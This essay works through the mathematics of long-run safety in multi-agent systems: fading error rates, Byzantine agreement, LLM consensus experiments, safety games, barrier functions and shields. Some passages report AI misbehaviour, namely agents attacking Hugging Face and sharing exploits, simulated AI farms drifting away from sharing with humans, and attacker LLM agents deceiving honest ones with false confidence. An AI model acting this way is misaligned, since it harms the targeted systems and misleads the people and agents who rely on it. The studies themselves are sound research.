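
### Mistake rates that fade

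Agents that learn by trial and error often experiment less as they gain experience. Suppose the robots' deviation rate in round t is 0.01/t^A, so a larger A means a faster decline. The hazard of leaving the safe convention then falls like 1/t^(4A), and that of leaving the unsafe one like 1/t^(7A). By the finite-sum rule, the hazards of leaving the safe convention have a finite sum only if A is above 1/4, and those of leaving the unsafe one only if A is above 1/7.

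| How fast the deviation rate fades | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| A at most 1/7 | It switches forever, but the unsafe convention's share of rounds approaches 100% |
| A above 1/7, up to 1/4 | It is certain to lose the safe convention and eventually stays unsafe forever |
| A above 1/4 | If it starts safe, it may stay safe forever |

For A = 1/3, a population that starts in the safe convention has a less than eight in a million chance of ever leaving it. For A = 1/5, the population is certain to leave eventually, but it takes about 10²⁴ rounds for the probability that it has left to reach one half.

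Benaïm and colleagues prove more generally that if the rate of mistakes fades slowly and smoothly enough, the share of time spent in each state converges, with probability one, to the long-run share that applies when the rate is constant and very low. How slowly it must fade depends on the energy barrier, e, which is the number of deviations the population needs to escape from its deepest trap on the way to the stable state. The main theorem requires A to be below 1/(2e), which is 1/8 in the warehouse, where e is 4. For models in which a population without mistakes never moves, they sharpen the condition, which here becomes A below 1/4, in line with the table.

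Earlier results used the coradius, which can be much larger than the energy barrier. In one example, the population needs N steps to reach the stable state, and each step takes b deviations. The coradius is bN, but the energy barrier is only b, because the population can stay where it is after each step without further deviations. Deviations can therefore become rare much faster than the coradius suggests without trapping the population before it reaches the stable state.

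In the warehouse, convergence means that the robots lose the safe convention, although economists tend to treat convergence as good news because it makes the starting point irrelevant. An owner whose robots start out safe should want experimentation to fade quickly. Slow fading is better if the robots start in an unsafe convention and the safe one is stochastically stable.

### AI agents with constitutions

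*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) applies these methods to populations of AI agents. Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops, and two farms must trade to brew beer. A farm sends part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and farms that invest more are more likely to take over the dead ones and pass on their own constitutions, which are short lists of written principles. Generosity toward humans therefore leaves a farm with fewer descendants. Generosity can survive only if farms, which can read one another's constitutions, refuse to trade with those that don't share with humans.

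Sharing can fail even if every farm starts out sharing with humans and rejecting partners that don't. A farm that stops rejecting selfish partners loses nothing, because nobody checks for this, and as more farms stop, selfish ones find partners again. Adding a rule to reject farms that accept selfish partners creates the same problem, because nobody checks for the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite list of such rules can fail in this way. A recursive rule, which also rejects any farm that lacks this same rule, prevents the failure, because a lone mutant then finds nobody to trade with and dies out.

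Several mutants at once are another matter. Suppose a share u of farms are selfish and the rest are norm enforcers, which follow the recursive rule and send a share s of their beer to humans. The two types never trade with each other. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability u and invests everything, so it invests u on average, while an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u). For s = 1/2, selfish farms start to win once they make up a third of the population, but enforcers need two thirds to win it back. If one farm is replaced at a time and mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of enforcers among N farms is

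(1 − s)^(N−1)/(1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

That is 0.2% for ten farms with s = 1/2, and it approaches zero as N grows. Like the robots' safe convention, norm enforcement resists small disturbances but loses in the long run.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares with humans and rejects selfish partners only when its own type has a large enough majority. In a minority it behaves like a selfish farm, so selection doesn't work against it. In the two-type model with s = 1/2, it must not share until its type has a two-thirds majority. With this threshold, as mutations become rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. The rest of the time, humans may receive little or nothing.

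Chassang also ran simulations with 100 farms, in which the language model gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. Each constitution had ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, trades with anyone | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Rejects partners that don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
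| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent a larger share to humans than simple enforcers did, but hardly more beer, because they turned down many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent about a quarter more beer than either, a borderline significant difference with ten runs each. Under their constitution, which also differed from the one in the theory, farms were to share 30% even with partners that made no commitment to humans, and to judge the state of the population from the average share of beer returned in the last round.

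Sharing declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Rare coincidences can't produce a collapse within 100 rounds, though Chassang uses the long-run formula to help explain this one. In the same model, a single selfish mutant in a population of 50 has about two chances in a billion of taking over from norm enforcers. The simulated farms changed far faster. In each round, 40 of them were new, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles, and every farm then revised its whole constitution. Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to save computing costs. Steady erosion of the principles is a more likely cause of the decline than a rare cluster of mutants.

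Chassang acknowledges that a language model has many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. The pragmatic enforcers' guarantee, however, assumes equal mutation rates in both directions. If mutations away from their constitution were 100 times as common as mutations back, the guaranteed long-run share would drop from half to about 1%.

The theory also treats mutations as independent, which may not hold when agents communicate. Chassang draws on reports about the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents shared exploits and plans on a message board. One of them posted a mistaken account of how the evaluation scored their task, and later agents accepted it. When one agent's error can cause many others in this way, a large population offers much less protection than the exponent k implies.

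## Agreement among agents when some are faulty

In the warehouse, the safe convention survives as long as no more than three of the ten robots drive by mistake in the same round. Engineers deliberately build this kind of tolerance into computer systems. A bank may keep its accounts on several computers that vote on the order of every transaction, so the accounts stay correct even if one computer breaks down or an attacker takes it over.

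In Byzantine agreement, the hardest version of this problem, N agents exchange messages to settle on one value, and up to f of them may behave arbitrarily. A faulty agent may stay silent, send nonsense or tell different agents different things. The honest agents follow the rules but don't know which of the others are faulty.

Computer scientists require a solution to provide both safety, which means that honest agents never make conflicting decisions, and liveness, which means that every honest agent eventually decides. Either is easy to achieve alone, since agents can avoid conflict by never deciding, or be sure to decide by consulting no one. Which matters more depends on the task. If two robots can't agree on which enters a corridor first, they lose some time, but if both act as though they have the right of way, they may collide. In an aircraft's flight controls, failing to decide could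 be as dangerous as making conflicting decisions.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. One of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor and gave contradictory orders, lieutenant 1 receives the same messages, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 obeys his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

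Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one has two true orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

Reaching agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could reach agreement despite one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals, which is impossible.

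The argument relies on a traitor's ability to lie about what someone else said. Digital signatures prevent such lies, and with them 2f + 1 agents are enough, according to Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport. But this assumes that agents notice when a message is missing. If messages can be delayed for any length of time, an agent can't tell a faulty partner from a slow one, and 3f + 1 agents are again needed, even with signatures.

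Since f of the N agents may stay silent, an agent can't wait for more than N − f votes before it decides. Any two groups of N − f voters have at least N − 2f members in common. If N is greater than 3f, that overlap is larger than f, so it includes at least one honest agent. An honest agent votes for only one value, so the two groups can't approve different values.

### From a threshold to a long-run risk

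A protocol for four agents guarantees agreement if at most one is faulty, but nothing enforces that limit. Suppose each agent deviates independently with probability ε in each round, and is restored before the next. The probability that more than f of them deviate in the same round is

C(N, f+1)ε^(f+1)(1 − ε)^(N−f−1) + … + ε^N.

If each of four agents deviates independently with probability ε = 0.01, the probability that at least two deviate at once is 6(0.01)²(0.99)² + 4(0.01)³(0.99) + (0.01)⁴ = 0.000592. Because this probability is constant over time, the mean wait for such an event is one divided by it.

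| Agents | Faults tolerated | Chance of exceeding the threshold in a round | Mean wait | Chance within 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 1,700 rounds | 99.7% |
| 7 | 2 | 3.4 in 100,000 | 29,000 rounds | 29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.0 in a million | 500,000 rounds | 2% |

Every three extra agents reduce the risk about seventeenfold, but with any finite number of agents, the number of faulty ones will almost surely exceed the threshold eventually. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues therefore want designers to state guarantees as probabilities, as storage companies already do (*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, 2025). They calculated that with a 1% failure rate, PBFT, a well-known protocol for Byzantine agreement, is both safe and live with probability 99.94% for four computers and 99.997% for seven. These figures match the first two rows of the table.

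Above the threshold, agreement is no longer guaranteed, but it may still occur because the faulty agents may do nothing that splits the others. Frank and colleagues count a set of failures as safe only if it cannot lead to conflict. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) likewise assumes that faulty agents act in the most damaging way possible, and calls its calculated reliability a lower bound. So if deviations are independent, the probabilities in the table are upper bounds on the risk.

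Adding agents helps much less when each one is unreliable. At ε = 0.2, the chance that the number of faulty agents exceeds the threshold is 18% for four agents, 15% for seven and 12% for ten. When ε is above one third, larger groups do worse because the expected share of faulty agents is more than the group can tolerate. At ε = 0.4, the chances for the same group sizes are 52%, 58% and 62%.

The threshold f also obscures a choice between safety and liveness. Under the 3f + 1 rule, five agents tolerate only one fault, the same number as four. But adding a fifth agent to PBFT raises the number of votes required for a decision from three to four, and any two groups of four voters share at least three members. Decisions can therefore conflict only if at least three agents are faulty, while two faulty agents can block a decision.

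| Agents | Votes required | Mean wait until decisions could conflict | Mean wait until agents could get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1,700 rounds | 1,700 rounds |
| 5 | 4 | 100,000 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| 7 | 5 | 29,000 rounds | 29,000 rounds |

Five agents are less likely than seven to make conflicting decisions, but they get stuck far more often. I would choose five for the robots at the corridor, where a stall causes a short delay and a conflict may cause a collision.

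If agents can crash but never mislead anyone, agreement needs only a simple majority, so 2f + 1 agents tolerate f faults. For Raft, a popular protocol of this kind, Frank and colleagues found that nine computers that each fail with probability 8% are as reliable as three that each fail with probability 1%. Using more machines of lower quality may therefore save money.

### When all copies fail together

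All of these figures assume that agents fail independently, which Frank and colleagues adopt for simplicity while warning that real faults cluster around software updates, changes in workload and newly discovered security holes. Agents that are copies of one model also share that model's flaws. Suppose that in each round all copies fail together with probability c, and that otherwise they deviate independently as before. If P is the binomial probability from the formula above, the chance of exceeding the threshold becomes

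c + (1 − c)P.

This can never be less than c. With c at one in 10,000, the mean wait falls from 1,700 rounds to 1,400 for four agents, from 29,000 to 7,500 for seven, and from 500,000 to 9,800 for ten. Adding more copies cannot raise the mean wait above 10,000 rounds. As with the radio interference in the warehouse, testing one copy at a time would hardly reveal the problem.

Using different models can lower this floor if they fail for different reasons. Ten agents tolerate three faults, so no model may supply more than three agents, which requires at least four models. Suppose two models supply three agents each, two supply two each, and each model has its own one in 10,000 chance of failing as a whole. The mean wait is then about 62,000 rounds, six times as long as with copies of one model. It is still far short of 500,000 because, when a model with three copies fails, a single fault among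 the other seven agents is enough to exceed the tolerance.

Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of computers maintain by voting, had a failure of this kind on December 4, 2025. Nearly all computers running Prysm, one of several programs for taking part in the vote, ran out of resources while processing certain messages, according to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell as low as 75%. Ethereum needs two thirds of the votes, weighted by the money each voter has at stake, to make blocks final. Participation stayed above that level, which Patrick, in *What broke Ethereum’s Fusaka upgrade?*, attributes to the variety of programs in use and to quick fixes. If more than a third of the voting weight had depended on Prysm, the same bug could have stopped blocks from becoming final.

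### Faults that accumulate

The binomial calculation also assumes that faulty agents are restored after every round. Otherwise, faults accumulate and eventually exceed any fixed threshold. The table gives the mean number of rounds until this happens for independent deviations at ε = 0.01.

| Agents | Faults tolerated | Restored every round | Restored every 10 rounds | Never restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
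| 4 | 1 | 1,700 | 205 | 59 |
| 7 | 2 | 29,000 | 440 | 51 |
| 10 | 3 | 500,000 | 910 | 48 |

If faulty agents are not restored, larger groups fail sooner. Four agents lose their guarantee of agreement when half are faulty, ten when 40% are, and a very large group when just over a third are. At ε = 0.01, a third of the agents become faulty within about 40 rounds.

Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, restore every computer on a schedule, whether or not it shows signs of trouble. An attacker may control a machine that appears to work normally, so faults could build up unseen if the system waited for symptoms. A timer regularly interrupts each computer and hands control to a small program in memory that an attacker can't alter remotely. That program restarts the computer and repairs its data with help from the others. The system staggers recoveries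 so that no more than f computers recover at once.

Castro and Liskov's system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the computers become faulty within a window of vulnerability. The window is roughly the time it takes to restore a faulty computer and replace its secret keys. Castro and Liskov could keep it between two and ten minutes with little effect on speed.

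The proviso is an assumption about how quickly faults appear: Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery*, require recoveries to be faster than the maximum fault rate that the system's designers assumed. A recovery may come too late on a network with no limit on delays, and Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, concludes that no system on such a network can rule out running short of working computers. Recovery keeps the hazard low instead of letting it climb toward one, but even when recoveries are on time, independent faults will almost surely exceed the limit in some window.

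Acting on symptoms as well can shorten the wait for repair. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) compares several policies in systems under attack. Without recovery, the service was available almost none of the time, while a controller that responded to signs of intrusion kept it available almost all of the time. Availability under fixed schedules was in between and depended on how often each computer was restored. Starting with nine computers instead of three doubled the very low availability without recovery and made almost no difference under the other policies.

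No schedule of recoveries lowers the floor c if every computer returns with the same flawed software. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that copying a service is of little use when the copies tend to fail together. They suggest giving the copies different operating systems, administrators and locations, and possibly installing a newly scrambled version of the program after each recovery.

### Language models that try to agree

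The classical theorems guarantee agreement only when honest agents follow a suitable algorithm. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models could reach agreement with instructions in plain English instead. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

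In 600 runs with no faulty agents, groups of 4, 8 and 16 reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Agents based on Qwen3-14B, an open model, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those based on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. All agents saw the same messages, so the rule "adopt agent 1's first proposal" would have worked every time.

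Warning agents that some of them might be Byzantine reduced agreement even when none were. Groups using the larger model agreed in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and agents rarely stopped on an invalid result, so the groups lost liveness far more often than safety. The voting rule contributed to the timeouts. With four Byzantine agents in a group of twelve, stopping took eight votes, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the Byzantine agents refused. Unlike the traitors in the generals problem, the Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message.

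Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven Byzantine ones. In 30 trials for each number of Byzantine agents, the groups often failed to agree well below that limit. In smaller tests with six Byzantine agents, none of ten groups agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

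Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical consensus theory. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when it was set for six Byzantine agents but there were fewer, as this table of ten trials per cell shows.

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with six values removed from each end |
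|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row suggests that, besides removing hostile messages, the filter helps honest agents converge by narrowing the range of numbers they can choose from.

The filter kept working even beyond the classical limit, when more than seven agents were Byzantine. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some attack can succeed beyond the limit. The Byzantine agents in this experiment pushed toward very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range might evade it. The samples are also too small for a long-run guarantee, since even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

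A designer could avoid much of this trouble by letting ordinary software handle the voting and using the language models only to propose values. But the agents could still agree on a wrong answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, studied questions with known correct answers and proposed a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers the question, scores its neighbors' answers itself, and discards up to F answers that score below its own, starting with the worst. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

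Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents report their confidence in their own answers. In one test, seven agents worked on 100 mathematics problems. Four used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and one was an attacker that submitted weak answers and claimed complete confidence. A majority of the honest agents ended with the correct answer on 78% to 79% of the problems under the new method, depending on which agents could communicate with each other, and on 38% to 49% under CP-WBFT. The attack targeted CP-WBFT's weak point, so other attacks might produce a smaller gap.

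The new method mostly protected honest agents from bad advice. In a test on a mathematics competition, four honest agents using GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers. Exact agreement with three Byzantine agents classically requires ten agents in total, but here the honest agents could judge the answers for themselves and did not have to match one another. Their majority was correct on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. But all four had answered every problem correctly before they communicated, so they would have scored higher by keeping their original answers.

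Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of attack. They warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbors. Copies of the same model may also be confident in the same wrong answers, in which case adding more copies to the vote would not help.

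## Games in which an agent must stay safe forever

The rules for Byzantine agreement protect honest agents no matter how the faulty ones behave, as long as few enough agents are faulty. Computer scientists use a model called a stochastic safety game to study the same kind of worst-case guarantee for agents that move through a changing environment, such as robots in a building.

The game has a finite number of states, some of them safe. In every round, all players choose an action simultaneously, and the state and the chosen actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A team of players tries to keep the game in the safe states forever, while the opponents try to force it out. In the version that Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, all players see the current state, and the team commits to a strategy before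 the opponents choose theirs. A team can win in three senses:

- **Sure winning:** under the team's strategy, no possible sequence of events leaves the safe states.
- **Almost-sure winning:** the team's strategy keeps the game safe with probability one, whatever the opponents do.
- **Limit-sure winning:** for every λ > 0, however small, the team has a strategy that succeeds with probability greater than 1 − λ. It may need a different strategy for each λ.

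The last two can differ when the team has to reach a goal. In an example from Brice and colleagues, two robots must get through a guarded door. Each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. The team wins if exactly one robot crosses while the guard scans the other. If the guard catches the robot that crosses, or if both hide, the robots try again. If both cross, they get stuck in the doorway and lose.

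Suppose each robot crosses with probability p in every round, independently of the other. The team wins each round with probability p(1 − p) and loses with probability p², so it eventually wins with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.01, it wins 99% of the time, after 100 rounds on average. The team can bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes by making p smaller, but the game then takes longer. It can't reach 1, because the guard can always stop a lone robot that crosses predictably, and any attempt to surprise the guard carries some risk that both robots cross. If the robots could share a coin toss to decide which one crosses, they would win with probability 1.

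### Why near-certain safety means certain safety

This gap disappears when the aim is to stay safe. A team that can make the risk of ever leaving the safe states as small as it likes can also reduce it to zero. To see why, consider a procedure that Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012) describe for two players in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*:

1. Start with all the safe states.
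2. Remove every state in which, whatever the team does, some response by the opponents has a positive chance of leading out of the remaining states.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form a safe core. If the game starts there, the team can stay safe forever by assigning each core state one joint action that cannot lead out of the core. This strategy requires no memory or randomness.

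Suppose the procedure removes the starting state. Let M be the number of joint actions the team can choose from, d the smallest positive probability of moving from one state to another, and n the number of safe states. However the team randomizes, it plays some joint action with probability at least 1/M, and the opponents can choose their actions to counter it. In each round, the game therefore moves a step closer to an unsafe state with probability at least d/M. It reaches an unsafe state within n rounds with probability at least (d/M)^n.

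No strategy can reduce the risk below this floor, so the team cannot win limit surely. The floor may still be very low, for example about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ when M = 4, d = 0.01 and n = 3. A team that cannot win in any of the three senses may therefore face a risk its owner would happily accept.

If the procedure removes every state, the opponents have at least this chance in every block of n rounds, whatever has happened before. They can then make failure certain, by the block argument in the University of Bristol's notes.

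Earlier proofs covered two-player games, including those in which a team's members share their random choices and so can act as one player. Brice and colleagues extended the result to teams whose members randomize privately. For each whole number m, they consider the set of team strategies that are safe with probability at least 1 − 1/m against every opponent. If the team wins limit surely, none of these sets is empty, and each contains the next. The sets are also closed, meaning that if strategies in a set approach a limit, that limit is also in the set. Since the space of all team strategies is compact, at least one strategy belongs to every set. That strategy's risk is at most 1/m for every m, so the risk is zero.

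That strategy also wins surely. Any possible violation happens in some round, after finitely many moves that each had a positive chance, so it has a positive probability.

The argument fails for the guarded door because the sets there are not closed. As p shrinks, the robots' strategies approach the strategy of never crossing, which never succeeds. Safety games avoid this problem because the probability of a violation by any given round depends on only finitely many choices, so small changes in those choices have only a small effect on that probability.

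A computer can quickly decide whether a team can stay safe forever, but deciding whether a team without shared randomness can reach a goal limit surely is NP-complete. No known method for the second problem is fast in every case.

Outside the safe core, the team's best chance of staying safe is below one, and aiming for it may take extraordinary precision. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) shows this with a game called Purgatory Duel. Before each escape attempt, a coin toss makes one player the guard and the other the escapee. The guard hides a number, and the escapee must guess it correctly N times in a row to win. A guess that is too high loses the game, while one that is too low only ends the attempt. If play never ends, the player whose aim is safety wins.

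To play this game near-optimally, both players must choose some actions with a positive probability that is doubly exponentially small in the number of states. A player who picks such an action by mistake even once in a billion rounds could be picking it far too often, so near-optimal strategies may be useless to agents with any realistic deviation rate.

### A robot that can stop

The corridor becomes a safety game if the robot that always kept right can also stop. Stopping is safe whatever the other robot does, but a robot that stops makes no delivery in that round.

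| | Other robot keeps right | Other robot swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passes | Delivery | Collision |
| Robot stops | No delivery, no collision | No delivery, no collision |

The robot's safety guarantee depends on how an engineer models the other robot. If both robots are on the same team and never deviate, they can keep right forever and surely win. If the other robot is an opponent, only stopping is safe. Stopping is also the only safe action if the other robot is a teammate that swerves with probability ε > 0, because any action with a positive chance of a collision can lead out of the safe core. Under sure safety, this holds whether ε is one in a trillion or one half.

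A robot that always stops never collides, but it makes no deliveries. A robot that passes K times and then stops forever avoids a collision with probability (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 0.001, it can make 10 deliveries if its owner accepts a 1% risk of collision, and 105 if the owner accepts 10%. A robot that passes forever will almost surely collide.

Making deliveries less and less often does not let the robot keep delivering forever with a positive chance of never colliding. Suppose the robot passes in round t with probability p_t, chosen in advance. The hazard is εp_t, so by the finite-sum rule the robot has a positive chance of never colliding only if the probabilities p_t have a finite sum. That sum is also the average number of passes the robot plans to make. With p_t = 1/t, it plans infinitely many passes and is certain to collide. With p_t = 1/t², it has a 99.8% chance of staying safe forever,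 but it plans an average of only 1.6 passes in total.

As long as every pass carries the same risk, no schedule lets deliveries continue forever with a positive chance that no collision ever occurs. To make that possible, the owner would have to change the game, for example by building a wall down the middle of the corridor. A swerve could then no longer cause a collision, so passing would be in the safe core.

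### Limits on what others can do

Many physical systems don't have a short list of states. Engineers instead look for an invariant set, a region the system never leaves once inside. If the system stays inside under every possible disturbance, the set is robustly invariant.

Suppose a robot drives down the center of a lane with a wall one meter away on each side. In every round, the robot corrects half of its distance from the center, and then passing robots push it sideways by some distance d. If x is its position relative to the center, its next position is x/2 + d.

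If no push exceeds 0.4 meters, a robot between the walls can be at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 meters from the center in the next round. The whole lane is therefore robustly invariant, and the robot never hits a wall. This holds whether the other robots push at random, follow a pattern or coordinate against it.

If pushes can reach 0.6 meters, five pushes of at least 0.55 meters in the same direction will drive the robot into the wall from anywhere in the lane. If the pushes are random and independent, and pushes this large have a positive probability, a run of five in the same direction is certain to happen eventually.

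Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that this pattern is general. Their theorem covers systems that move in discrete rounds according to known, continuous rules, with a closed and bounded safe region. The disturbances are independent, follow the same distribution in every round, and come from a known bounded range in which every neighborhood of every value has positive probability. Under these conditions, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting point if and only if the safe region contains a robustly invariant set.

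A system of this kind has a chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach a state from which even the worst sequence of disturbances cannot make it unsafe.

### When the noise has no limit

Engineers often model disturbances with the normal distribution, which allows shocks of any size, so no bounded region is robustly invariant. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that the system will eventually leave any bounded safe region with probability one. They therefore calculate the risk of leaving over a limited number of rounds.

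Their tool is a barrier function h, which assigns a number to every position and is at least zero exactly where the system is safe. Without noise, the system stays safe forever if

h(next position) ≥ αh(current position)

for some α between 0 and 1. The value of h can then shrink by at most a factor α per round, so it never becomes negative.

With noise, Cosner and colleagues require only that the average value of h in the next round is at least αh + β, where β is a constant. Let M be an upper limit on h and h₀ its value at the start. If β is at least zero, the probability of leaving the safe region within K rounds is at most

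1 − (h₀/M)(α + β/M)^K.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, under which a quantity that never becomes negative and does not increase on average is unlikely ever to climb far above its starting value. The proof applies this to a quantity built from M − h, which rises as the system approaches danger. A similar formula covers negative values of β.

For the robot in the lane, h = 1 − x² is a suitable barrier function, with M = 1. If the pushes average zero and have a standard deviation of σ meters, the average of h in the next round is 1 − x²/4 − σ², so α = 1/4 and β = 3/4 − σ². For a robot that starts in the center of the lane, the upper bound on the risk is then 1 − (1 − σ²)^K, which is the survival formula with σ² in place of the hazard.

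With σ = 0.1, the formula shows that the risk of hitting a wall is at most 9.6% over ten rounds and 63% over 100. A direct calculation for normally distributed pushes shows that the actual risk over 100 rounds is less than one in 10¹⁵. At one round per second, the mean wait for a collision is billions of years.

The barrier function used here is crude, and the bound must hold for any distribution of pushes with the same average and spread, including those where rare pushes are very large. The bound is still a valid guarantee, but an engineer who mistook it for an estimate would reject a good robot.

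A controller that only checks h at the robot's expected next position would calculate 1 − x²/4. It would leave out σ², the loss of safety due to noise. Cosner and colleagues correct for this in their controller.

The formula assumes that the other agents' pushes are independent and have the same distribution in every round. A robot that pushes harder whenever its neighbor is close to the wall violates this assumption, even if the average and spread of its pushes over a whole day match the assumed values.

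Some controllers limit only the risk in the next instant. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that risk still accumulates over time, however small the limit. They instead calculate in advance, for each state, the probability of staying safe over a longer period. At every moment, the controller then chooses actions that keep this probability above a threshold. It needs to look only an instant ahead because the calculated probability already accounts for later risks.

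The length of the period still matters. If the controller keeps the risk over the next 100 rounds at or below 1% at every round, the rule still permits a 1% risk in each successive block of 100 rounds. The total risk over 10,000 rounds could be as high as 63%.

### Permanent guarantees from a limited sample

Engineers seldom know the exact distribution of disturbances. Wu and colleagues show that a finite sample of disturbances can still support a guarantee for all time. They first look for a robustly invariant set, inside which a system faces no further risk. They can calculate this set from the range of disturbances alone. Then they use samples to show that a system starting outside the set is likely to reach it without an accident.

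The method searches for a function that must grow by a fixed factor in every round until the system reaches the invariant set. Since the function has an upper limit, the system must arrive within some number of rounds, K. If each round fails to produce the required growth with probability at most p, the system stays safe forever with probability at least

(1 − p)^K.

This looks like the formula for a robot that makes K deliveries and then stops. In both cases the risk ends after K rounds, so the guarantee does not shrink as the horizon grows.

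The samples might be unrepresentative, so the guarantee comes with a level of confidence. If the function has m adjustable coefficients, a failure rate of at most p with confidence 1 − δ requires

(2/p)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. For p = 0.001, 99.9% confidence and 20 coefficients, that is 53,816 samples. If the system needs at most ten rounds to reach the invariant set, it is then safe forever with probability at least 99%.

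This guarantee is permanent only because the disturbances are assumed to stay within a range, and no sample can establish that they will. If the largest of 53,816 pushes was 0.38 meters, a later push could still be 0.6 meters. When the disturbances come from other agents, the range has to include everything those agents might ever do, however rarely. In the corridor, that includes an occasional swerve, so stopping is the only permanently safe choice.

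### Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and replaces any that it classifies as too dangerous. The agent can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the shield relies only on a model of the environment.

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead out of the safe core and allows all others. It is therefore perfectly safe within the model, and it never interferes with an agent that was already perfectly safe. In the corridor, however, it blocks every pass whenever ε is positive, so the robot makes no deliveries.

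*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that accept a limited risk instead, such as a 10% chance of ever reaching a bad state. The paper shows that a shield can exceed this limit if it blocks only actions that raise the risk by more than some tolerance, because the risks from allowed actions can add up. In the corridor, an extreme case, a shield that allows any action adding at most 0.1 percentage points of risk will allow every pass when ε = 0.001, so a collision is certain eventually.

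A shield in the corridor could solve this by counting passes, and with a limit of 10% it would allow 105 and block the rest. In general, though, a shield also needs information about what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Heck and colleagues prove with a simple example that no shield can enforce a limit on risk without interfering with at least one acceptable agent.

In one example, a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. It can then stop or drive recklessly, and reckless driving always causes a collision. The owner accepts a total collision risk of 50%. A robot that drives recklessly only in the left corridor meets this limit, and so does one that drives recklessly only in the right. A shield that never interferes with either robot must allow reckless driving in both corridors, so it also allows a third robot that drives recklessly in both and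 always collides. The shield can't block only the third robot because it has no information about what a robot in one corridor would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about situations that did not arise, is safe, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best about those situations, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but offers a weaker guarantee.

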